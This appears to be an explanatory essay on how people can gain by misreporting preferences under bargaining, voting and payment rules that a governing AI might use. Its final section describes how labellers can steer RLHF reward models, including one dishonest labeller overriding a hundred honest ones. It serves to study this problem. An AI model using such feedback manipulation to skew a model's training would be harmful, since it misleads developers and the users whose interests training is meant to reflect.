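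When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel (1981) showed in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that the results can still be reasonable. If two people lie as well as they can, one stable outcome is the division they would reach honestly if they had equal amounts of money and bought the goods at market prices. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* extends this to any number of people when the rule adds up their utilities, each measured on a 0-to-1 scale. Both results are about goods that can be divided, where each person cares about her own share, so they are less reassuring when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as whether to allow a new weapon.

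Asking people for less detail doesn't necessarily stop them from gaining by misreporting. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that Nash bargaining is not strategyproof even when people can only say whether each item is worth 1 or 0 to them. Kıbrıs reports a theorem by Lloyd Shapley that, for two people and an unlimited range of possible agreements, the only bargaining rules that use only people's rankings, ignoring how strongly they feel, are dictatorships and the rule that always picks the fallback.

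### False fallbacks and threats

People can also gain by changing what the AI believes about their fallback, which is how they would fare without an agreement. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* considers two people who both want as much cake as possible. Their rankings are identical, so a rule that used only rankings could treat them differently only because of their fallbacks.

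Suppose Ana and Ben are again dividing one unit, and each one's utility is now the size of their share. The Nash rule gives Ana half the unit, plus half the amount by which her fallback exceeds Ben's.

| What Ana does | Ana's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claims that she has a good alternative | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Threatens damage if there is no agreement | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.65 |

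Ana gains more by claiming a bigger false fallback. If she claimed 0.98, she would get 0.99, and Ben would still do slightly better than with nothing. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) finds that a negotiator can manipulate both the Nash rule and a rule that gives everyone equal gains. But Ben may do the same. If each claims a fallback of 0.6, no division satisfies both and they end up with nothing.

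Ana's threat works because it would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. A state could use the same method on a governing AI whose fallback is whatever would happen if the AI did nothing, by announcing that it would start a war in that case. A bluff works only if the AI believes it, but the state could also make the threat real by building missiles, which would work even on an AI that nobody can fool. The state could gain without ever starting the war, but everyone would still have to live with the missiles.

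A designer could define the fallback as the situation on some date before anyone had a reason to make threats. Building new missiles would then gain people nothing, but they could still lie about how well off they were on that date, and whoever was powerful then would keep the advantage. Maximizing summed utility requires no fallback, because it picks the same option whatever would happen without an agreement. But as Kıbrıs notes, it can leave some people worse off than they would be with no agreement, and those people would have good reason to resist the AI.

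### Helping the worst-off

If a rule favours whoever is worst off, the obvious lie is to claim to be badly off. Kıbrıs describes a version that gives everyone an equal gain over the fallback. Suppose the whole unit is worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Ana, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less. The rule gives Ben 1/3 and Ana 2/3, so each gains 2/3. If Ben says the whole unit is worth only 1 to him, he gets half. If he says it is worth 0.1, he gets 10/11.

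Ben's lie works because the rule compares his utility directly with Ana's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives each person the same fraction of their best possible result. Ben can no longer gain by dividing all his reported utilities by ten, but the earlier lie about risk works again. If Ana's utility from a share x is √x and Ben's is 1 − x, she gets a share of 0.38 when she is honest and 0.5 when she claims her utility is x.

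Other rules are based on how well off people are overall, rather than on how much they gain. Such a rule gives priority to the person who reports the worst life, so a liar who claims to suffer more takes help away from the person the rule was meant to help. The AI could check claims about income or illness against records, but claims about pain or despair would be harder to check. If enough people lied about their suffering, honest reports would no longer stand out. Someone could also let her own situation get worse so that her claim became true, and no check for honesty would catch this.

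### Unanimity and vetoes

Under a unanimity rule, the AI makes a change only if everyone prefers it to the status quo, so nobody can end up worse off in their own judgment. But Kıbrıs points out that under such rules any one person can force the status quo, while an agreement needs everyone.

Suppose an AI is considering two plans for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Plan P would give each of them a benefit of 5. Plan Q would give Ana 9 and the others 2 each. All three prefer either plan to the status quo, and the AI favours P because its total is higher, 15 against 13. If Ana pretends that P would make her worse off, only Q has everyone's support, so the AI chooses Q. Compared with P, Ana gains 4, and Ben and Cleo lose 3 each.

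Ben could try the same trick, objecting to both P and Q in the hope of a third plan that favours him. If Ana objects to that one, nothing passes and all three lose. Nash studied a similar contest in 1953, in which two people each name a demand and will probably end up with the fallback if their demands are incompatible. Kıbrıs explains that when incompatible demands are almost certain to lead to the fallback, the stable demands come close to the result of the Nash bargaining rule. But this assumes that the players know what the options are worth to each other, which false objections are designed to hide.

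Under strict unanimity, any one of eight billion people could block a plan by lying about their preferences. If the rule required 99% support instead, blocking a plan would take more than 80 million people, which no individual could do alone but a large state could still organise. CEV sets a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about, so a version that relied on what people said would reward them for overstating their objections.

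### A parliament of delegates

Newberry and Ord designed their parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In a governing AI, simulated delegates could represent people's reported values instead of moral theories.

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Before voting, the delegates can negotiate by proposing new options, agreeing on compromises, or trading a vote on one motion for a vote on another.

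Proportional chances voting is meant to prevent a majority from ignoring everyone else. Suppose 60 delegates want A and 40 want B, and each side values its own choice at 1 and the other side's at 0. A compromise, C, is worth 0.8 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority. Under plurality voting, the majority can elect A. Under proportional chances, if everyone votes for their favourite, the majority can expect 0.6 and the minority 0.4, so both sides do better by agreeing on C.

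This rule adds negotiation to a random dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie under a random dictatorship, but the negotiation creates one. If the majority report that C is worth only 0.5 to them, their delegates will turn it down, because they can expect 0.6 from the lottery. They will hold out for a compromise closer to A, and the minority's delegates should accept any compromise worth more than 0.4 to them. If no such compromise exists, the lie backfires and both sides are left with the lottery.

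A lottery could pick an option that almost nobody wants, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a lottery, but then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know about it. Newberry and Ord suggest that the same kind of stipulation could deal with strategic voting.

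This may work well when the values come from one person, but it fails if the public supplies them. The AI can keep its delegates ignorant, but the people they represent may know how the system works. Suppose the people in the majority report that C and every other compromise are worth only 0.5 to them. Their 60 delegates then refuse to compromise and all vote for A, which wins outright. The majority gets 1 instead of 0.8 and the minority gets 0 instead of 0.7, the outcome that proportional chances voting was supposed to prevent.

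Vote trading rewards another kind of lie, which is pretending to oppose something in order to trade the opposition away. Suppose a group doesn't care whether the AI builds telescopes on the Moon, but knows that another group wants them badly. The first group can pretend to hate the idea, then have its delegates drop their opposition in return for votes on something it does care about.

Control of the agenda can matter as much as the votes. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equal groups, which rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In votes between pairs, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option, whoever sets the order can choose the result. Someone who wants A has B face C first. B wins and then loses to A.

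A group that knows the order of the votes can also gain by lying. The people who rank the options B, C, A can see that B will beat C and then lose to A, their least favourite. If they pretend to prefer C to B, C wins the first vote and then beats A, so they get their second choice. The people who rank the options A, B, C then get their last choice instead of their first.

Proportional chances voting on all three options at once would give each a one-in-three chance, whatever the order. But someone still has to decide which options to put on the ballot and which decisions to combine. Newberry and Ord would leave this to common sense. They note that delegates who vote on small decisions separately can make a series of choices that every group likes less than another available series. Voting on everything at once would avoid this, but would be too complex in practice.

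### Comparing the lies

A lie that helps someone under one rule can hurt them under another. People who would suffer badly without an agreement benefit from hiding this under a Nash rule, which gives less to those with poor fallbacks, but benefit from exaggerating it under a rule that helps the worst-off.

| Rule | Profitable lie | What the liar must know about the others | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
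| Summed utility without a fixed scale | Report enormous numbers | Roughly how large their numbers will be | Anyone who reports modest numbers |
| Summed utility from 0 to 1 | Give the main rival a 0, or hide how bad a hopeless option is | Which options are close to winning | People who prefer the rival |
| Nash bargaining, lying about risk | Seem less risk-averse, if the agreement itself is safe | Nothing, if they are dividing one good and can't claim to enjoy risk | The other party |
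| Nash bargaining, lying about the fallback | Claim a good alternative, or threaten damage | How little they would accept and what would hurt them | People with the most to lose if there is no agreement |
| Helping the worst-off | Understate one's well-being or gains | How badly off they claim to be | The people who really are worst off |
| Unanimity | Object to a plan one likes, to get a better one | Which other plans they would all accept | Everyone else, or everyone if two such objections clash |
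| Parliament of delegates | Reject good compromises, or feign an objection and sell it | What they would concede, and how they will vote | Minorities, if the option with the most votes secretly wins, and groups that pay for empty concessions |

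## Which rules reward honesty, and what do they cost?

A designer who wants honest reports has to weaken one of the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. She can restrict the preferences people may have, choose outcomes partly at random, or charge people for influence. She can also accept a rule that isn't fully strategyproof, where some lies still benefit the liar, but only slightly. Each approach relies on assumptions that often wouldn't hold for a governing AI.

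### Medians

Suppose five people are choosing what share of the world's output to invest for future generations. Their favourite shares are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and their preferences are single-peaked, like those about the drinking age. The AI asks each person for their favourite share and picks the median, 30%.

The person who wants 30% has no reason to lie. The two who want more would like to raise the result, but they are already above the median, so reporting a higher number changes nothing. If one of them reports a number below 30%, the median falls, which she likes even less. The same is true in reverse for the two who want less. With any other numbers, and whatever the others report, a false report can only leave the median where it is or move it away from the liar's favourite.

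Groups can't gain by misreporting together either. The result rises above 30% only if at least one of the three people who want 30% or less reports more than 30%, and that person would like the new result less.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) studies rules that ask each person only for her favourite point on a line. It proves that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction, then it takes the median of people's reports and some fixed ballots added by the designer. With five people there are four fixed ballots. Two at 0% and two at 100% cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Three at 0% and one at 100% give the second-lowest report, so the AI invests only 20%, and four of the five people want at least that much. If 0% stands for doing nothing, this rule is a strategyproof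 way to meet Yudkowsky's wish that bringing something about should take more agreement than preventing it.

The median ignores how strongly people feel. If everyone minds each percentage point away from their preferred figure equally, it also gives the smallest total loss. But if the person who wants 80% minds each point ten times as much as the others do, 80% gives the smallest total loss, and the AI still picks 30%. She has no way to report how strongly she feels, and a rule that let her do so would give everyone else a reason to claim they feel just as strongly.

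Most decisions also have more than one dimension. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) includes the case where preferences are separable, meaning that what someone wants on one dimension doesn't depend on what happens on the others. The AI can then take a median on each dimension, and honesty is still best. But the combined result can be worse for everyone than another option. Suppose three people each want full funding for their own project and none for the other two. The median for every project is zero, so the AI funds nothing. If each person's loss is the sum of the squared gaps between what she wants and what she gets, everyone loses 1. If the AI had funded each project at one third, everyone would have lost only 2/3.

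When preferences aren't separable, meaning that what someone wants on one question depends on the outcome of another, people can gain by misreporting. Suppose the AI asks five people how much power it should have and how much human oversight, each from 0 to 100, and takes the median answer to each question. Dana wants power at 80 and oversight at 90, but if oversight is weak she wants power as low as possible. She can tell from the others' reports that oversight will end up at 20. On power, the others report 10, 20, 60 and 70. If Dana honestly reports 80, the median is 60. If she reports 10, it is 20, which she much prefers.

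The restriction on preferences cannot be relaxed much. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, identified the largest sets of preferences under which rules in this family stay strategyproof. All of these sets still require a form of single-peakedness, and the form depends on how the rule divides power among people.

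A governing AI could use medians to set single quantities, such as a tax rate or a pollution limit, once it has settled what those quantities depend on. A choice between whole futures involves thousands of quantities that interact as Dana's two do. Whoever divided that choice into separate questions would also greatly influence the answers.

### Random dictatorship

Nobody can gain by lying under a random dictatorship, whatever people's preferences are, because only the drawn ballot counts. But the rule never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first, and with many competing visions the loss can be far worse than in Gibbard's example with two people. Suppose a thousand equally large groups each want the whole world to follow their own way of life. Each group values that outcome at 1, living under another group's way of life at 0, and a plan in which every group governs its own territory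 at 0.9. Under a random dictatorship, each group has a one in a thousand chance of getting its way, for an expected value of 0.001. The plan would give every group 900 times as much.

The rule could also carry out extreme wishes. If one person in a million would choose to end humanity, that choice has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. The AI could remove such options before the draw, but if it used people's reports to decide which ones to remove, people could again gain by lying, as with any shortlist.

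If resources can be divided, the AI could skip the lottery and let each person direct an equal share. This removes the risk of losing everything, and honesty is still the best strategy as long as people don't care what others do with their shares. But someone who wants to prevent cruelty everywhere does care, and she could get nothing beyond her own share.

Designers of real systems have accepted weaker incentives for honesty to avoid this kind of waste. Israel used to assign medical graduates to hospitals by random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a random order and each takes her favourite of the places left. *The redesign of the medical intern assignment mechanism in Israel* notes that this made it completely safe to report true preferences. The system that replaced it gives students tradable probabilities of getting each place, and an honest ranking is no longer completely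 safe. The paper suggests that students are unlikely to exploit this much in practice, but recommends watching for it.

### Payments

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the option with the highest total value, as summed utility does, but charges people for changing the result. Each person pays for the loss that her presence causes to everyone else. If x* is the option that the AI picks and vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for option x, then person i pays

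pᵢ = (the highest total of vⱼ(x) over everyone except i, for any option x) − (the total of vⱼ(x*) over everyone except i).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value three policies as follows, in coins.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A wins. Without Ana, B would have won and given the other two 60 coins' worth of value. A gives them nothing, so Ana pays 60 coins, which leaves her 10 ahead. Removing either Ben or Cleo would not change the winner, so neither of them pays anything.

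Ben could make B win by claiming that it is worth 60 to him, which would raise its total to 80. He would then have to pay 50, because the others get 20 from B and could have had 70 from A. B is really worth only 40 to him, so he would lose 10.

This works in general because Ana's report doesn't affect the first part of the formula. Her value from the chosen option, minus her payment, equals her own value plus everyone else's reported value for that option, minus that first part. She therefore wants the AI to pick the option with the highest total, and it does that if she tells the truth, so honesty is her best choice even if the others lie.

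The guarantee only covers people acting alone. If Ben and Cleo both claim that B is worth 100 to them, B wins with a total of 200. Cleo's claim would have beaten A without Ben's, so Ben pays nothing, and Cleo pays nothing for the same reason. Two people who trust each other can therefore override Ana without paying anything.

The AI also has to do something with the money, and handing it back can reward lying. If it splits Ana's 60 coins between Ben and Cleo, Ben can raise his claim for B from 40 to 49. A still wins by 70 to 69, but Ana now pays 69, and Ben's half of that is 34.5 coins instead of 30. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if people may value the options in any way, no strategyproof payment rule can always pick the option with the highest total and also hand back exactly what it collects. The AI can return part of the money by basing each person's rebate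 only on what the others reported. A city could give the rest to another city, but an AI that governs everyone has no outsider to give it to, so it would have to destroy the rest or leave it unused.

Unequal wealth causes a different problem, because the mechanism adds up what people are willing to pay. If Ana is a billionaire, her 70 coins may mean less to her than Cleo's 20 mean to Cleo, so A may be the wrong choice even if everyone is honest. Giving everyone the same amount of money at the start would not fully solve this, because people would still differ in how much they need it. The proof that the mechanism rewards honesty also assumes that a coin is worth the same to a person however many she has left.

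If the AI controlled all resources, people would need to pay with something that each person wants for herself and whose worth does not depend on the decision. The AI could give everyone an equal allotment of energy or land and take payments from it. This might work for a decision about a local park, but not for one about whether private property should continue, because the allotment might be worthless under one of the options. It also suits people who want things for themselves better than people whose values concern the whole world. Someone who mainly wants to end animal suffering might give up her entire allotment for a little influence, and she would also care about what the AI did with everyone else's payments. The AI could instead issue tokens that buy only influence over later decisions, but a token's worth would then depend on what those decisions are and how many tokens others have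 left.

People may also be unable to say what a policy is worth to them in coins. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines VCG payments with questions that only ask people which of two allocations they prefer. Its main example is households that get paid for shifting their electricity use. The planner estimates each household's costs from its answers, then sets the payments. Honesty is approximately the best strategy, because with high probability the most a household can gain by answering falsely shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions. Asking a hundred times as many questions therefore cuts this maximum gain to about a tenth. The proof assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of features the planner already knows, which is plausible for laundry and heating,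 but nobody has such a list of features for the far future.

Quadratic voting is a simpler approximation to these payments. A person who casts v votes on an issue pays v² coins, so each extra vote costs more than the last. Someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many votes, but only if people agree on how likely one more vote is to change the result. Quadratic voting is also open to collusion, because ten votes cost one person 100 coins, while ten friends can cast one vote each for 10 coins in total.

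### Linking many decisions

People may say honestly which decisions they care about most if claiming to care about one means giving up the same claim on another. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a general result that needs no payments.

In the opening example, two people have to choose between a and b. Each person prefers one option either strongly (worth 2 to her) or weakly (worth 1), and her four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, the one with the stronger preference should win, with a coin toss if they are equal. This is impossible with a single decision, because everyone would claim a strong preference.

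Now suppose there are two decisions. Ana wants a in both and Ben wants b in both, but Ana cares strongly about the first and Ben about the second. If both always claim to feel strongly, coin tosses settle both decisions and each can expect 1.5. If each may make only one strong claim, and both use it honestly, Ana wins the first decision, Ben wins the second, and each gets 2. Ana would do worse by putting her strong claim on the second decision, because coin tosses would then settle both and she could expect only 1.5.

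With K decisions, the rule fixes how often each person makes each kind of claim. In this example, a quarter of her claims must be strong claims for a, a quarter weak claims for a, and likewise for b. She can't exaggerate on every decision, so she can lie only by rearranging her claims. If she has no reason to expect Ben's claims to differ from one decision to the next, moving a strong claim from a decision she cares about to one she doesn't can only hurt her.

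The budget forces honest people to make some false claims. Over 100 decisions, someone might feel strongly about 55 instead of the expected 50, and would have to understate five of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the proportion of forced lies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so it is roughly a tenth for a hundred decisions and a thousandth for a million. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, found that a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty was too tight. The theorem holds once that bound is loosened, and the proportion of lies still goes to zero.

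The theorem applies to any rule whose average results can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, and it doesn't require comparing one person's feelings with another's. Someone who is as honest as her budget allows gets close to what she would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. The gains from collusion also vanish as K grows. To achieve this with more than two people, the AI checks whether a group's claims are related to someone else's in a way that chance wouldn't explain, and replaces suspicious claims with random ones. People can be free to opt out, but only of the whole package of decisions. If they could opt out of individual decisions, some could gain by lying and then opting out wherever the lie had gone badly.

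An AI that decides millions of matters would have a large K, but Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that a person's feelings about one decision are statistically independent of her feelings about the others and of other people's feelings. An environmentalist's views on a dam, a motorway and a mine are not independent, and neither are the views of people who share a religion. The check for collusion could therefore treat an honest religious community as a conspiracy and replace its members' claims with random ones. The theory also adds up a person's gains from each decision separately, so it leaves out cases where one decision affects the value of another, such as decisions about a railway line and a station on it.

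The AI must also know in advance how often each person feels strongly. If it gives everyone the same budget, a person who cares about most things has to pretend that she doesn't. If it sets budgets from earlier reports, people have a reason to exaggerate in those reports to get a bigger budget later. Linking therefore looks most useful for large numbers of similar and mostly unrelated decisions, such as where to put thousands of local amenities.

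One permanent decision about the far future is the worst case, because K is 1 and the budget has no effect. Adding a million small decisions wouldn't help much, since everyone would use a strong claim on the big one. Dividing the far future into many decisions, such as one per galaxy, would help only if people wanted different things in different galaxies. Someone who wants no torture anywhere feels equally strongly about every galaxy, but the budget would force her to say she feels weakly about half of them. Spreading the decisions over time has a limit too, because people who care less about later decisions have less to lose by using up their strong claims early.

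### Large populations

A designer could also accept a rule that isn't strategyproof and rely on a large population to shrink the gain from lying. In a 2019 paper, Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a rule strategy-proof in the large if the most anyone can expect to gain by lying goes to zero as the population grows. They assume each person treats the others' reports as independent draws from a known distribution in which every report is possible. An auction where winners pay what they bid fails this test, because bidding less than the item is worth still saves money, even with a million bidders.

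In a large vote, one person gains almost nothing by misreporting because her ballot almost never changes the result. If eight billion people each chose between two options by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one more ballot would decide the result is about 1 in 110,000. If each voter instead had a 51% chance of choosing the first option, that chance would be practically zero.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. Honesty and lying leave the voter almost equally well off, so a slight reason to lie could be enough. In the Japanese elections that Kawai and Watanabe studied, most voters seem to have been willing to vote strategically even though one ballot hardly ever decides a seat. The argument also depends on a person's potential gain staying the same size as the population grows. A voter who cares about everyone may believe that a lie would make all eight billion people better off.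 A 1 in 110,000 chance of doing that is worth as much to her as helping more than 70,000 people for certain, and this number rises with the population.

A coalition's gain need not vanish. In the coin-tossing population, one option would nearly always lead the other by less than 200,000 votes, so a group of 200,000 people who voted together, only 0.0025% of the population, would nearly always decide the result. Real votes are usually less evenly balanced, so a coalition would have to be larger, but a state or a widely used AI assistant could organise one. Of the rules above, medians protect best against this, because no group can use false reports to get a result that all its members prefer.

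### Lying when honesty is best

Even a strategyproof rule produces honest reports only if people understand it or trust someone who does. The best evidence comes from the matching of American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Each student ranks the programmes that interviewed her, and the programmes rank the students. An algorithm then applies to each student's first choice on her behalf. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, whose applications go to their next choices. A programme will drop someone it has provisionally accepted if it ranks a new applicant higher. Listing an unlikely programme first therefore doesn't reduce a student's chances at her other choices.

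Some complications make the real system not quite strategyproof. But Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites simulations in which only 0 to 9 of the 20,000 to 25,000 students each year could have gained by lying. In 2012 he surveyed students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. Of the 561 whose answers he analysed, 17% said their ranking did not match their true preferences. This included about 5% who said they had chosen it strategically, two people who said they had made a mistake, and 11% who gave another reason.

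The 5% is the safer estimate of misunderstanding. Many of the students with other reasons mentioned a partner, family or location, so they may have ranked the programmes in the order they wanted and taken "preferences" to mean only how good each programme was. But participation was voluntary, and people may not notice or admit that they have been strategic. These students were also highly educated, cared a lot about the result, and could read on the official website that honesty was best. Most people reporting their values to a governing AI would know less about how it worked.

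In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) asked third-year students at one American medical school what would affect their rankings. Of the 140 who answered, 63% said that how competitive they thought they were would matter at least moderately, although it shouldn't affect an honest ranking. The students were predicting what they would do, so this is weaker evidence about real behaviour than Rees-Jones's survey.

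Evidence from Israel comes from applicants' rankings rather than from what they say about themselves. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines admissions to graduate programmes in psychology, some of which offered the same place both with and without funding. According to Rees-Jones, applicants commonly ranked the unfunded version above the funded one. Hardly anyone can have preferred to go without the money, so they presumably thought that asking for less would improve their chances.

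These lies could not help the people who told them and could lose them a better place. Rees-Jones also found that strategic misreporting was more common among students with weaker academic records, so the losses may fall mostly on people who find the rule hard to understand. A governing AI could reduce the problem by choosing a rule that is easy to explain. People can see why honesty is best more easily when the AI draws one ballot from a hat than when it charges VCG payments. But the AI would still be wrong to treat every report as sincere just because nobody could gain by lying.

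## What happens when AI systems learn from people who want to sway them?

Language models already learn from the combined judgements of many people, so some of the problems a governing AI would face have arisen on a smaller scale. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues describe in three steps.

1. People called labellers look at two answers that a language model has given to the same request and say which is better.
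2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the labellers' choices.
3. They train the language model to give answers with high scores.

The second step turns many people's choices into one set of scores. It commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller picks answer A over answer B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

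where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to pick either. If A is one point ahead, she picks it 73% of the time.

Developers who use this model assume that there is one correct set of scores and that labellers depart from it only by chance. Training therefore treats real disagreement as random error. If 60% of choices favour A over B, the best fit puts A about 0.4 points ahead, whether every labeller wavers between the two or 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

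### An accidental Borda count

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, among others, with showing that this kind of training amounts to a voting rule, usually the Borda count. The simplest case, in which every labeller compares every pair of answers once, shows why. The scores fit best when each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the reward model ranks the answers by their wins. These wins are Borda points. With four answers, a labeller picks her favourite three times, her second choice twice and her third choice once.

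If Ruth, Sam and Tess had compared their four policies in pairs, A would have won eight comparisons and B seven. Tess could still get B by falsely saying that she prefers C and D to A, which would take away two of A's wins.

Real labellers see only a few of the possible pairs, so an answer's wins depend partly on which rivals it met. This gives whoever chooses the pairs some influence. Conitzer and colleagues add that the Borda count handles near-copies badly, and that a chatbot may often produce several nearly identical answers. Tess's trick of adding near-copies of B could therefore happen by accident.

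Some developers have a language model judge the answers against a list of principles, so they need fewer labellers. But people who want to sway the system then have a reason to influence whoever writes the list.

### One liar among a hundred labellers

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labellers try to steer the result. In their model, each of k labellers compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has known features, such as how detailed or warm it is, and each labeller gives each feature a weight. An answer's worth to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. An honest labeller chooses between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from her real weights, while a dishonest one chooses as if she had different weights. The developers want the language model to behave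 in the way that is worth most to the labellers on average.

Suppose one labeller, Ana, cares only about detail, and another, Ben, cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest and the developers add up their values, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But Ana can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Answer A then seems worthless to her, so its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75. B wins, and Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work when the developers try to please the least satisfied labeller instead.

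Their most alarming example has one liar who ruins the result for everyone else. Here is a version with numbers:

- A hundred honest labellers care a little about accuracy. Each gives it a weight of 0.01, although the method allows weights as high as 1.
- Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else.
- Answer B scores 0 on accuracy. It scores 0.1 for mentioning a product that the last labeller likes, and 0.995 for emojis, which nobody cares about.

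If everyone is honest, A wins by 0.99 to 0.1. If the last labeller pretends to care only about emojis, with a weight of 1, B wins by 0.995 to 0.99. She gains 0.1 and the others lose everything. Making the product less prominent would shrink her gain, but she would still have a reason to lie, so one labeller can destroy nearly all the value for a very small gain.

This example depends on the model measuring strength of feeling by how consistently someone chooses. The honest labellers care so little that they would pick A over B only 50.2% of the time. To outweigh the other 99, the liar need only pick B about 73% of the time. If the developers rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, the honest labellers would win by 99 to 1. The example therefore shows the risk of letting people exaggerate freely, as under summed utility without a fixed scale. On equal scales, one liar among a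 hundred would change the result only when the others were almost evenly divided.

Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work on training methods that tolerate a certain fraction of corrupted feedback. These methods are designed for a few saboteurs and offer less protection if every labeller has a reason to exaggerate.

### The price of honesty

Changing the method so that nobody can gain by lying can make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, any such "strategyproof" method sometimes achieves only 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of labellers. With a hundred labellers, this is 1%.

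The proof turns an election into a labelling problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own. A voter's first choice is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and all the others almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two kinds:

- A dictatorship. Suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and her second choice first. Her favourite wins and is worth about 1 in total, while her second choice would have been worth almost k.
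- A rule with only two possible winners. Everyone might agree that both are worth almost nothing.

Developers could also draw one of the k labellers at random and train the model on her choices alone. This is the simplest method that gives labellers no reason to misreport. If no answer has a negative value for anyone, it achieves on average at least 1/k of the highest possible total value across labellers. This is because the labeller drawn gets at least as much as she would from the answer with the highest total, the others get at least 0, and each labeller is equally likely to be drawn.

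The random labeller can do worse when some values are negative. Suppose Ana's favourite is worth 1 to her and −1 to Ben, Ben's favourite is worth 1 to him and −1 to Ana, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to both. The compromise has a total value of 1.8, but the draw always gives a total of 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bound to methods that use chance, but their proof considers only mixtures of dictatorships and rules with two possible winners. It leaves out rules such as picking a labeller at random and then tossing a coin between her first and second choices. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. In the proof's example, where everyone has the same second choice, it achieves about half of the best possible total.

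The bound does hold in a harder example. Suppose each labeller likes a thousand answers almost equally, but the other labellers like only one of those answers, which could be any of them. Her choices don't reveal which one it is, so a method that uses only one labeller's choices finds the compromise about once in a thousand tries.

The bound also holds only when there are many possible answers. If there are only ten and none has a negative value, picking one at random achieves, on average, at least a tenth of the best total, even with a million labellers. But a language model can give far more answers than it has labellers, and a governing AI could presumably choose among more futures than it has citizens.

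### A median of labellers

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own bound by restricting the problem. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from her own choices.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices.
3. For each feature, find every median that is possible if each labeller's true weights lie somewhere in her range.
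4. Judge each way of answering by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one that comes out best.

The method assumes that the model's average level on each feature can be adjusted without affecting its level on any other, so that the possible combinations form a box. The best behaviour is then to turn each feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative. Each feature becomes a separate majority vote between two options, where honesty is the best strategy.

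If the developers knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. In practice they have to estimate the weights, and someone with a mild preference may choose so erratically that the estimate points the wrong way. She can make her preference clearer by exaggerating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the most she can gain is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is lower when the developers can learn more from those comparisons about all the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons would halve the maximum gain.

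They also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best average value, with two parts roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The second part grows with the number of labellers. Keeping it constant with ten times as many labellers would require a hundred times as many comparisons from each. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the method might need fewer comparisons in practice, but the guarantee offers no assurance for a population of billions.

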